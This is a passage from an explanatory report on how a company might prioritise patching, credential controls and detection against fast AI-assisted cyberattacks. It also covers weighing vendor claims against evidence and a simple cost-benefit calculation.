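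The company can't install every fix in three days, so it has to choose. It should immediately fix any flaw that the US agency CISA lists as actively exploited. But CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so for software that faces the internet, waiting for the listing would use up the days when a fix helps most.

Fast fixes also don't protect against flaws that attackers find first. For those, the company can take systems that customers don't need off the public internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and separate the ordering system from office computers. CyberInsider also recommends tightly limiting cloud credentials, quickly replacing any that leak, and monitoring for unusual use of computing power and APIs. The chatbot's account also needs a spending limit. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant dealt with cases in which thieves ran up more than $100,000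 of AI charges in a day, and up to $1 million in total.

GTIG says attackers who use the new tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave plenty of traces, so they are easier to detect than their speed might suggest. The company could automatically disconnect any office laptop that behaves like one of these tools, but have a person decide whether to disconnect the ordering system, because a false alarm there would stop sales. GTIG expects the tools to become stealthier, so the team should test these rules again by February, when the forecast period for more sophisticated attacks begins.

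### Reacting to publicity, or waiting for proof

Much of the evidence in this example comes from companies that sell security products. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* says that people can't keep up with attacks at machine speed, then recommends Google's own AI defence service. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold*, published after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, argues that if attackers automate 90% of an attack, defenders must automate 90% of their detection and response. That doesn't follow, because a fix that removes a flaw works equally well whether a person or an agent tries to exploit it.

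The company can't ignore these sources, because the firms that respond to break-ins are often the only ones that know what happened, but it can separate their findings from their advice. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Hultquist says that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale. He then calls for "agentic defence". His finding supports fixing known problems faster at least as well as it supports buying an AI product.

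If a break-in costs $600,000, spending $40,000 a year on faster fixing pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 6.7 percentage points. The estimated reduction in the table is 21 or 22 points, and the decision would be the same even if the invented 0.2% were three times too high. An automated defence product at $250,000 a year would need to lower the chance by 42 points, more than the whole risk in the table. It might still be worth buying if it also stopped phishing and attacks on unknown flaws, but the seller would have to provide evidence of that.

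Waiting for certainty is risky because confirmation arrives late. GTIG published its report of the six-hour credential theft on 8 September, at least ten weeks after the theft. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, but CrowdStrike first reported an attack on 7 October, and the FBI's alert followed more than five weeks later. A company that acted only on official alerts would have been about three months behind the attackers. Security Boulevard notes that AISI expects access to restricted cyber abilities to spread over time, which is a reason to prepare before anyone has confirmed an attack that uses them.

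The company can therefore act early when a measure is cheap, easy to reverse and useful against all kinds of attackers, and ask for stronger evidence before it buys something expensive. It should also write down now what would confirm GTIG's forecast, for example a named victim of an attack in which agents did everything from choosing the target to stealing the data. Otherwise, someone could claim in May 2027 that the forecast came true, whatever had happened.
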